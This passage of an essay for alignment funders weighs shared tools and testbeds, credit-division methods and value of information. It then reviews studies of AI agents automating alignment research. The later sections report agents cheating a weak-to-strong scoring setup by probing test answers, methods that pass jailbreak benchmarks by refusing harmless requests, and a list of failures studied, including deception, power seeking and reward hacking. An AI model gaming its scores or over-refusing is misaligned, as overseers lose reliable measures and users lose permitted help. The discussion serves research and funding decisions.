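The last difference is who has the data. The Protein Data Bank grew because journals could demand deposits from scientists who needed to publish. AI companies do not need to publish in journals, and they own the most informative models and records of model misbehaviour. A charity can require its own grantees to share what they make, and the caBIG working group recommended such a rule for cancer research. Getting the rest would take a government or an agreement among the companies.

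### What an alignment funder can still use

Quality control is the strongest lesson to carry over. A contaminated cell line may not be what its supplier thought, and model organisms have a closely similar problem. Researchers download and use them on the assumption that they differ from an ordinary model in one known way, but Wang and colleagues found that many published organisms had also lost the ability to explain themselves. A small centre could test each organism for the planted trait, general ability and consistent answers, publish the results with the files, and withdraw organisms that fail. Testing would be worthwhile even if each organism were used for only a year or two, because a bad one can waste many groups' time within months.

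Funders can also start with software that somebody already relies on. Inspect and Petri both qualify, since the organisations that built them needed them for their own tests. A proposal for a national platform to serve every alignment researcher, with no particular experiment that needs it, looks more like caGRID. Requiring the grant agreement to name a user would have exposed that problem at the start. Outside review would have helped too, and funders should not waive it just because a project counts as infrastructure rather than research.

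Common formats are cheap and seem to last. They were the part of caBIG that even its critics wanted to keep, and the Protein Data Bank has replaced its original file format while keeping the data. In alignment, a standard record of how someone trained a model organism would let other researchers compare results across dozens of them, and would stay useful after the organisms were obsolete.

The 1% that the Protein Data Bank spends on preservation is a less reliable guide to upkeep budgets, because software that has to work with constantly changing models needs far more attention than a file of atomic coordinates. One per cent of the Alignment Project's £27 million would be £270,000, which is less than the £360,000 that a year of Inspect Evals would cost with fuller staffing.

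Funders should also plan for a tool's closure. Once laboratories depend on a tool, closing it abruptly damages research that may be sound, as the caBIG working group recognised when it asked for help for those users. A grant for an alignment tool could reserve some money for moving users to a replacement, which matters more in alignment because tools go out of date so quickly.

The weight a funder gives to the hope of another AlphaFold should depend mainly on how much time is left before AI systems become dangerous. Some alignment material could stay useful for decades. Complete training records of small networks, which both the Alignment Research Center and Timaeus could use, will be as accurate in twenty years as they are now, and a future theory might need them. Storing them costs little compared with training the networks again. But a funder who expects dangerous AI systems within five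 years should value such an archive for what researchers can do with it in that time, and count any later use as a bonus.

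## How to estimate the value of an indirect payoff

An enabler, such as an archive of training records, is valuable only for what researchers do with it. A funder has to estimate how much the enabler will help other people's research, and then how much that research will improve safety. Funders can watch researchers use a tool, but nobody has measured how much any alignment agenda will improve safety. If an agenda is going to fail, a tool that makes its researchers 20% faster only makes it fail sooner, though that can be useful too.

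### A formula for the estimate

A funder can still split the estimate into parts and find out which of them decide the answer. For an enabler that serves several agendas, its value V is

V = f × Σ vᵢsᵢgᵢ

where the sum runs over the agendas.

- vᵢ is the expected value of the work that agenda i will do during the enabler's useful life. It equals the benefit if the agenda succeeds, multiplied by how much this work raises the chance of success.
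- sᵢ is the share of that work that uses the enabler.
- gᵢ is the proportion by which the enabler makes that share more valuable.
- f is the fraction of the enabler's useful life that passes before a substitute would have appeared without the grant.

The maintained testbed from the earlier example cost £420,000 and stayed useful for two years. Suppose it is a set of deceptive models that serves three agendas, and that another group would have released something similar after 12 months, so f is ½. All the numbers are invented, and values in pounds are the most the funder would pay for the work.

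| Agenda | Value of two years' work | Share using the testbed | Gain in that share | Gain over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie detection | £10m | 40% | 15% | £600,000 |
| Monitoring | £8m | 25% | 10% | £200,000 |
| Debate | £20m | 5% | 10% | £100,000 |

The gains add up to £900,000. Half of that is £450,000, so the testbed is just worth its cost. Debate is the most valuable agenda but adds the least, because its researchers hardly use the testbed.

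| Change to one assumption | Value of the testbed |
|---|---|
| None | £450,000 |
| Substitute arrives after 6 months | £225,000 |
| Substitute arrives after 18 months | £675,000 |
| No substitute within two years | £900,000 |
| Lie detection worth £1m | £180,000 |
| Lie detection worth £100m | £3,150,000 |
| Debate worth £2m | £405,000 |
| Debate worth £200m | £900,000 |

The estimate depends most on the value of lie detection, because lie detection researchers rely on the testbed most heavily and experts could easily disagree about that value by a factor of ten or more. But a funder can't settle that disagreement before the next grant round. The whole sum also scales with when a substitute for the testbed would appear, and a funder could narrow down that date with a few phone calls to other builders and funders.

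The formula adds up the agendas, which overstates the total if they would all solve the same problem, or if they succeed and fail together as in the hedging example. It also assumes that half the gain is worth half as much. *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) argues that people who assess charities often wrongly assume that benefits vary smoothly with the scale of the work. A testbed with half its budget may be unusable, and improving a lie detector may change nothing until it is good enough for a company to rely on. Some users do work that has no safety value or makes AI more dangerous, and a funder should count that work as zero or negative.

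### Whether someone else would have paid

Timaeus is an example of estimating f. In late 2023, four Manifund grantmakers gave $143,200 to the team that became Timaeus, its first research funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund later gave $500,000. Richardson, in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, thinks Timaeus would probably have got the later money anyway, so he credits the early grants only with letting it start several months sooner and with more financial security. On that view, the early donors should count the value of those months and leave out most of what Timaeus has published since. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus agrees about the months, but he is also fairly sure that the early public grants helped the team win later funding. If he is right, the early donors can claim more credit.

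A grant may also free another funder's money. *Shapley values* (Sempere 2019) gives the example of a charity that spends $1 million on bednets. Without the charity, a government department would have spent $500,000 on bednets. The department instead spends that money on something half as valuable, which is worth as much as $250,000 of bednets. The charity has therefore added $750,000 of value ($1 million + $250,000 − $500,000). A charity that pays for a testbed the UK AI Security Institute would have partly built itself should likewise subtract the value of that part and add the value of whatever the Institute's engineers do with the time saved.

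Substitutes may now arrive sooner, because there is much more money and a good tool that one funder turns down has a better chance elsewhere. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organization committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. However, Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing good proposals and is short of staff to assess them, so a small request for maintenance funding could still go unfunded for a long time.

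### Dividing the credit

Suppose a gain of 100 would disappear entirely if either a tool or an agenda were missing. Counterfactual accounting compares what happened with what would have happened without the tool or without the agenda, so it credits each with 100, although the total gain is only 100.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides a joint gain among its contributors. Each contributor gets the average of what it adds across every order in which they could arrive. Suppose a tool and a research agenda produce a gain of 100 together and nothing apart. Whichever arrives first adds nothing and the other then adds 100, so each gets 50.

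Sempere prefers the Shapley value, partly because the shares it assigns always add up to the total value. He gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who both invented calculus. Either would have done it without the other, so the counterfactual value of each is zero, while the Shapley value gives each of them half the value. The same applies to two groups that separately build the same testbed.

A funding decision should account for what other people have already committed to. In the table below, a different funder considers each project and expects the other project to go ahead. Costs are in the same units as the gain of 100.

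| Situation | Using counterfactual value | Using Shapley value | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agenda already has its money, and the tool costs 60 | Fund the tool | Refuse the tool | Fund the tool |
| Neither has money, and each costs 60 | Fund both | Refuse both | Refuse both |
| Neither has money, the tool costs 30 and the agenda costs 60 | Fund both | Fund only the tool | Fund both |

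If the agenda will go ahead anyway, the counterfactual value is the right measure. The tool then adds 100 at a cost of 60, but a funder who credited it with only 50 would reject it. If neither project has money, two funders who each count the full 100 can end up spending 120 to get it. The Shapley value prevents that mistake, but it fails when the costs are uneven. The two projects in the last row are worth funding at a combined cost of 90, but the agenda's funder would refuse to pay 60 for a share of 50.

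Sempere argues informally that if everyone maximised Shapley value per dollar, the total result would be the best possible. His argument treats each dollar as a separate contributor. In the last row, all 90 units of money are then necessary, so each has a Shapley value of 100/90, the total gain divided by the total cost. Funders who can talk to each other could directly compare the total gain with the total cost of the tool and the agenda together.

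The Shapley value is more useful after the work is done, for dividing a prize or judging grantees' records without counting the same gain twice. Even then, the shares depend on who counts as a contributor. In another of Sempere's invented examples, a charity's reminders lead 500,000 more people to get vaccinated. The charity gets credit for 250,000 of them if the government counts as one contributor, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary. Inspect relies on its maintainers, its users and the companies that supply models, so its share of any safety gain would depend heavily on how someone grouped them.

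### What usage measures miss

Funders usually have figures for use rather than for value.

| Measure | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Someone, or some program, fetched the tool | Whether anyone used it for research. Automated systems may fetch a new copy each time they run |
| Citations | Researchers mentioned it in papers | Use inside companies, use without credit, and citations without use |
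| Time saved | A task became faster | Whether the task mattered, and what people did with the time |
| Surveys of users | Which tools people value or lack | The people who did not reply, and what respondents would give up to have the tool |
| Changed release decisions | A test affected what a company did with a model | Confidential decisions, and flaws that developers fixed early because they expected the test |

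Changed release decisions are the measure closest to safety, but they are rare. If an evaluation changes no decisions in two years, it may be useless, or the models may have been fine, or developers may have prepared for it. Download counts are available every day but are little help in judging which of these is true. Time saved is a reasonable compromise if someone measures it. The survey of biological databases suggested that asking people to guess is less reliable, so a funder could instead time researchers on similar tasks with and without the tool.

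Surveys of alignment researchers can help estimate sᵢ, the share of work that uses an enabler. *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment* (Thibodeau, Kirchner and colleagues, 2022) is based on 22 responses. Respondents spent most of their time reading, writing, brainstorming and discussing ideas, none of which needs a testbed. But they differed widely, and one spent 70–75% of their interpretability time writing and debugging code.

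Another respondent, who ran experiments in reinforcement learning, spent half their time programming and about 15% developing ideas, but thought the ideas probably had the most impact. A funder who measured sᵢ in hours would overvalue a programming tool for this person. Respondents also described different bottlenecks, which call for different enablers. Some found it slow to turn ideas into code. One mainly struggled to know whether an idea was any good, and a good test might fix that, though better software would not. One respondent also worried that tools for digesting large amounts of scientific literature would help neutral or harmful research more than alignment.

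The survey can suggest questions, but 22 people are too few for reliable averages, and AI coding tools have probably changed how researchers spend their time since 2022. Degen (2026) launched a newer survey in *What open source tooling does AI safety research need*, asking researchers what they keep having to program themselves and which experiments they can't run because the tools don't exist. It was open until 1 September, and he doesn't seem to have published the results yet. His example of a useful answer is TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library that Neel Nanda built because the existing software frustrated him. Programming the same thing three times shows a need more reliably than asking for a tool, which takes little effort.

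### How grantmakers estimate and check value

None of the large alignment funders appears to have published a method for valuing indirect payoffs. The closest is the "S-process" of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* explains that advisers specify a marginal utility function for each application, which estimates how much good each further dollar would do. They adjust these functions after discussion, and then they and the funders simulate many ways of dividing the money. An adviser could give a tool a high value for the first $100,000, which would make it usable, and a low value for anything beyond $500,000. But the adviser would still have to judge what the tool's users will achieve in order to set these values.

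*Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding* (Wu and Dworkin, 2023) points out that common methods of reviewing science proposals leave the funder's utility function implicit, and proposes using forecasts to make it explicit. For an enabler, this would at least show where reviewers disagree. Two reviewers might give a testbed the same score even though one expects it to have many users working on a mediocre agenda and the other expects a single user working on a vital one.

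Coefficient Giving now makes grant decisions faster. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety. It has also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and at least one of its grantmakers' largest recommendations, $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, was for an enabler. Coefficient Giving treats the growing sums as a proxy for how many exciting opportunities it finds, and has not explained how it estimates their impact. If staff time is scarce and a delay of months matters, a quick, rough judgement can be better than a slow, careful one, but relying on quick judgements makes it more important to check the results afterwards.

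Such checks are rare. In *AI governance work needs much better monitoring*, Jack Lewars, who advises donors, notes that even GiveWell, a charity evaluator known for its rigour, began to review its past grants systematically only in 2025. GiveWell found that some had done much better than it had estimated and others worse. In alignment, the effects are harder to see. Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) reviewed early grants from a fund that supports AI safety, among other causes. It used public information and did not contact the grantees, because involving other people would have cost much more. A reviewer who relies on public information can find a paper but not a tool that a company uses privately.

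Richardson judged the Timaeus grant partly by its papers and its talks at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. He noted that a 2024 survey of alignment agendas, also grant-funded, got about half as many upvotes as the 2023 edition. He would still have endorsed that grant, though Nanda, who had helped fund it, was less enthusiastic. Upvotes and talks show that a work reached people, but not that it improved anyone's research. Richardson calls his conclusions low-confidence, and he was reviewing his employer's grants in a post that also asked for donations.

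Lewars proposes an improvement that takes little effort. Before the funder pays out a grant, it agrees with the grantee on a few results to look for, the grantee gives each a probability, and someone scores the predictions every year. He insists that the results be outcomes rather than activities. One grantee had boasted of making 20 policy recommendations but admitted when pressed that governments had fully or partly adopted only 20% of them. He writes about policy work, but the method suits enablers too. The makers of a testbed might give a 70% chance that two outside teams use it within a year, a 30% chance that a team drops a method because of it, and a 5% chance that a company changes a release. Across many grants, about 70% of the predictions made at 70% should come true. If far fewer do, the funder can discount that grantee's next forecast.

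Lewars thinks this should take a grantee about half a day. Someone with experience inside a grantee organisation replied that it usually takes longer, even for one funder, and becomes very time-consuming when several funders each want their own measures. Small teams that maintain software have the least time to spare for this, so their funders should agree on one list of measures.

### The value of finding out

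An evaluation can be valuable even if it never makes an agenda more productive, because it can prevent a serious mistake. Economists call this the value of information, which is how much better a decision turns out, on average, with the information than without it.

Suppose a funder has £5 million to spend on one of two projects. The first, a new training method, has a 40% chance of producing a £20 million benefit and otherwise produces nothing. The second is certain to produce a £6 million benefit. Without a test of the method, the funder should choose it, because it is worth £8 million on average.

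With a test that catches 80% of failing methods but also rejects 10% of working ones, there is a 36% chance that the method works and passes, which contributes £7.2 million to the average. There is a 52% chance that the test rejects the method and the funder switches to the alternative, which contributes £3.12 million. In the other 12% of cases, a failing method passes and the money is lost. The average rises to £10.32 million, so the test is worth up to £2.32 million. It would be worth £160,000 if it caught only 20% of failing methods, and nothing if the funder would back the method whatever the result.

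The comparisons that led Google DeepMind's team away from sparse autoencoders were a cheap test of this kind.

The same reasoning applies to releases. Suppose a new model has a 2% chance of a flaw that would do £300 million of harm, and a delay to find and fix the flaw would cost £10 million. The expected harm is £6 million, less than the cost of the delay, so the company releases the model. An evaluation that catches 60% of such flaws, with false alarms for 5% of sound models, would raise an alarm 6.1% of the time. The expected cost of the resulting delays is £610,000, and the expected harm from missed flaws is £2.4 million. The total falls from £6 million to about £3 million, so each use of the evaluation is worth about £3 million.

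If models learn to recognise the evaluation and it catches only 10% of flaws, its value drops to about £90,000, even though the numbers of downloads and companies using it stay the same. If the company ignores half of the alarms, the value halves. A funder who adds the value of information to the earlier formula risks counting part of it twice, because gᵢ may already include the time that researchers save by dropping bad methods sooner. In that case, only the effect on other people's decisions is new.

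### The same demands on complete solutions

Supporters of a complete solution should answer the same questions. The value of a grant to such a project is roughly how much the grant raises the project's chance of succeeding in time, multiplied by the chance that developers adopt the solution and by the benefit if they do. As with an enabler, the funder should subtract what would have happened anyway, because another team might have found a solution later.

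If the benefit is £1 billion, the chance of adoption is 50% and nobody else would succeed, a grant has to raise the chance of success by 0.09 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,100, to match the £450,000 testbed. A grant that raised it by 0.01 points would be worth £50,000, and one that raised it by 0.5 points would be worth £2.5 million. No available evidence can distinguish between these figures. Christiano estimates that the Alignment Research Center has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, but a funder needs to know how much one more grant would change that chance.

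This does not make enablers easier to value overall. The £10 million for lie detection in the testbed example also includes a guess about whether lie detection will work.

A funder can sometimes avoid the dispute by comparing two grants that serve the same agenda. The testbed raises the value of the lie-detection work by 40% × 15% × ½, or 3%. If giving the £420,000 directly to lie-detection researchers would raise it by 2%, the testbed is better however much lie detection is worth. If it would raise it by 5%, the direct grant is worth £500,000 and narrowly beats the testbed, even counting the £150,000 the testbed adds to the other two agendas. The researchers can say which grant they would prefer. But this comparison doesn't work for a long shot that none of the testbed's users are working on, so in that case the funder has to judge the agendas' relative value.

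The value of information can also favour research that aims at a complete solution. Suppose a £400,000 first year has a 50% chance of exposing a fatal flaw in a project that would otherwise get another £2 million. If the funder would then stop, the first year saves an average of £1 million for other work, not counting the chance that the project succeeds. Christiano thinks he may well find out early if his organisation's approach is wrong, which makes a short first grant worth more than his 10% estimate alone would suggest.

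## What automated research does to the choice

The value of a shared tool depends on what researchers could do without it, and AI systems that do research are changing that. These systems do some parts of research much better than others, which gives funders a reason to change how they divide their money. It is likely to go furthest on the parts that AI systems still do badly.

### An experiment on ten failures

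Agents are already good at fixing measurable faults. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that retrains models, with little human help, to reduce failures such as sycophancy. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested a similar approach on ten failures in small open-weight models. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier work, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and received a score. It then shared the result with the other four and tried again.

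The score came from three to five benchmarks for each failure. On each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where the baseline is the untrained model's score. They combined the shares with a geometric mean, which punishes uneven progress. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third gets 19%, although the ordinary average is 54%. A method that leaves any benchmark no better than before gets zero.

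The agents knew which benchmarks counted but never saw the test questions. The researchers also kept one benchmark for each failure entirely secret from them.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | What the secret benchmark used |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | New questions with repeated pushback |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request in disguise | An unfamiliar kind of disguise |
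| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | Work as an agent with tools |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage | New text-adventure games |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure | A different incentive to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group affect what it writes | Two-person scenes and new occupations |
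| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | Cases under a different regulation |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of the goal instead of pursuing the goal | Games in which reward conflicts with ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Science questions |

Anthropic, where two of the researchers work, reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For each of the ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and the models behaved better in almost all of the Petri audits.

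Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. These researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead, and their best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Each person had up to eight hours to write a proposal and could not revise it after seeing a result. The agents made about 150 attempts at each failure and counted the best, so part of their lead is luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without failing a check on the model's general ability. In a chart on deception that Anthropic publicised, agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but the 20% is an average over six researchers. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human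 proposal. Both methods trained the model to answer under pressure as it does when asked plainly, so the agents' main advantage may have been that they could keep trying.

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, not counting the processors. The study paid people $150 an hour, so one eight-hour proposal cost $1,200.

The check on general ability was weak. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a version of the study with a more cautious title, explains that the check reliably caught only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points. The best methods lowered the models' instruction-following scores for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning, which a company might well do.

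In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This trial is closer to what a company would want from automated alignment research, but Petri audits of the ten failures both guided the search and produced the final score, so the result provides little evidence about other failures.

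### What agents do with a poor test

The agents could start work at once because other people had already built the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues write that automated researchers have "nothing to hill-climb against" when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. People still had to choose among the published benchmarks. They read about 25 questions and 25 answers from each candidate to check that the answer key was right and that the model was misbehaving rather than misunderstanding the question.

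One benchmark for each failure would not have been enough. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, agents working on prompt injection received a score from only one benchmark. Their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that measure the same failure, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−12%).

The researchers repeated this with three larger teams working on jailbreaks, each scored on a different benchmark. Each team improved its score on its own benchmark, but on average their best methods barely changed scores on the other two. A model can also score well on such a benchmark by refusing nearly everything. On one benchmark, the methods that failed a separate check for excessive refusal closed 95% of the gap, compared with 43% for those that passed, so a funder who looked only at the safety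 score would have preferred the methods that failed. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

Agents also find flaws that the people who built the test did not know about. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) announced an experiment in April on training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. Methods were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of them spent seven days tuning earlier methods and closed 23% of the gap. Nine agents closed 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

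Some agents cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. One agent changed its answer to only one test question and checked whether its score rose, which revealed the correct answer. On mathematics problems, agents noticed that the most common answer was often right, so they no longer needed the weak model. When the researchers fixed these loopholes, the agents found others. The researchers then tried one of the best legitimate methods in Anthropic's production system. It improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance.

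People over-optimise proxies too, but agents can do it much faster. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect the problem to grow once agents design the measures as well as optimise them, because any flaw that reviewers miss in a measure will then affect all the research that relies on it.

### Research questions without a score

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse on questions that have no benchmark. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two good papers that were not yet public. They then asked authors from each paper to review the results. One question was how language models represent personas and how far researchers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model's input data no longer resembles its training data. The agents had six days and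 $3,000 of API credit for each question, plus computing power for experiments.

The agents did almost all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to step in only for a bug in the software that ran the agents. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they could not fix. But the reviewers scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

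The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' own, but the agents abandoned them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data and moved on to less interesting ones. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried a few ways to detect changed data. When these failed, it wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work, a conclusion one reviewer called "a huge leap".

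Better feedback would probably not have saved the papers. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same weaknesses as the human reviewers, but listed the fatal ones alongside minor complaints. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again, although both finished with more than half of their API credit unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, which made most of the same mistakes.

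Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach. Some of the core team disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI research will soon accelerate on its own. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model. The experiment measured agents working alone, so it does not show what a researcher could achieve by correcting them every day. Still, the same model did well in one study and badly in the other, which suggests that much of the difference came from having a score to improve.

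### Tests become the scarce input

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and trying ideas to designing evaluations. If they are right, evaluations deserve a larger share of the money for enablers. Tests for a failure that nobody can yet measure would once have given a few research groups something to work on. Now a team of agents could begin 150 attempts at a fix within days, for about $1,000 plus the cost of the processors.

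Results with single benchmarks suggest that a funder should pay for several tests of each failure, built by different people, along with checks for side effects such as excessive refusal. At least one test should stay secret. This costs more than a single benchmark. Tests also go out of date within months already, and agents may make them obsolete even sooner.

Some failures will remain hard to test however much funders spend. Chen and colleagues warn that the more difficult ones may appear only when a model works on a task for days. An agent that has to wait a week for each result cannot make hundreds of attempts, so alignment could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They suggest research on cheap, short tests that predict the results of long ones.

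However, tests may not stay scarce. Chen and colleagues also propose a system that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic evaluation. Such a system may be some way off, since METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful. Even so, a funder should be wary of a test that takes three years to build.

### Whether software is still worth paying for

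If agents can do most of the engineering, a funder has less reason to pay people to do it. This conclusion about grants is an inference from the results of Chen and colleagues and of Kirgis and colleagues, neither of whom draws it. Kirgis and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a similar agent built and released an iPhone app by itself.

In the earlier example of a £420,000 testbed, users gained £900,000 over two years, but the grant was worth £450,000 because a substitute would have appeared after 12 months. Suppose the same money had paid for ordinary software, and that agents would let another group produce a substitute after three months. The grant would be worth only £112,500. But if agents also cut the cost of building the software by 80%, to £84,000, the grant would still be worthwhile. Cheaper engineering is therefore a reason to make smaller grants for software and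 to ask applicants why an agent could not do the work, but not to stop funding it.

Writing code for one project is also easier than building a tool for other people. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents supplied a script that reproduced all of a paper's results, but the code was scattered across folders instead of organized into reusable parts. In one run, the agent also saved an access token, which works like a password, in the project's files. Somebody would have to clean up such code before others could rely on it.

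If every group had its agents write separate evaluation software, the groups would also find it harder to compare results. That is one reason to keep funding shared frameworks and common formats even when code costs almost nothing. Agents seem to benefit from sharing too. When Chen and colleagues stopped five agents from reading each other's results on sycophancy, the agents closed 17% of the gap instead of 23%, though this was a single run.

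Agents use a lot of computing power and do not make it cheaper. Training 150 versions of a model for 30 minutes each takes 75 hours on one processor, not counting testing. For academics who already struggle to get computing time, access to machines could become a more useful grant than software.

### Judgement and complete solutions

People may still have to judge whether the results together show that a system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that this task is "fuzzy", meaning it has no clear criteria for success, and that human judgement about it is systematically flawed. It involves deciding how far test results from today's models apply to the next model, and how to combine evidence from many studies that may share the same mistake.

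For example, suppose a company thinks it equally likely that its new model is or is not secretly working against it. Agents produce ten papers, and each paper's result is three times as likely if the model is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds that the model is safe are about 59,000 to 1 (3¹⁰). If all ten rest on one unproven assumption and amount to a single piece of evidence, the odds are only 3 to 1, which leaves a 25% chance that the model is dangerous. A company that mistakes the second case for the first could make a terrible decision even if every paper is correct.

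Bowkis and colleagues think that such errors will be harder to catch in agents' research than in people's. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Copies of one model are also likely to share blind spots. In most sciences, later experiments would expose a mistake, but a company that wrongly concludes that a powerful system is safe may release it before anyone finds the error.

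This supports research aimed at complete solutions, because that research starts from the question of whether a whole proposal would work. Bowkis and colleagues do not make that argument. Wen and colleagues come closer. They say that handing well-specified problems to agents would free people for the vaguer and riskier bets that most need human judgement, and research aimed at complete solutions is an obvious example. If agents can produce hundreds of partial fixes, a person who notices what all of them leave out, as Soares tries to do, becomes more valuable.

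But much of what would improve judgement is itself an enabler. Bowkis and colleagues call for better ways to supervise work that people cannot easily check, a theory that predicts how training generalises, and tests of agents on research projects whose results are already known. These would help people assess any other safety claim just as much as a complete solution.

It is also unclear how much human judgement research needs. Wen and colleagues think it debatable whether agents need good research taste or just a variety of starting points. In their experiment, nine agents improved faster when each began from a different direction. But Chen and colleagues found that agents that started from an experienced researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. Both experiments used problems with a score, so an agent could discover that an idea was bad by trying it. The experiment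 by Kirgis and colleagues had no such score, and the agents failed at choosing what to pursue.

Research that aims at complete solutions also has parts that agents could work on. The Alignment Research Center's contest scores algorithms on how well they estimate a network's average output, so agents could try thousands of variations. They would have no comparable score for deciding which behaviour the center should reward, which it considers the most neglected part of its plan. A funder of such a programme could expect agents to do more of the work on algorithms, and spend the grant on people who can work out which behaviour to reward.
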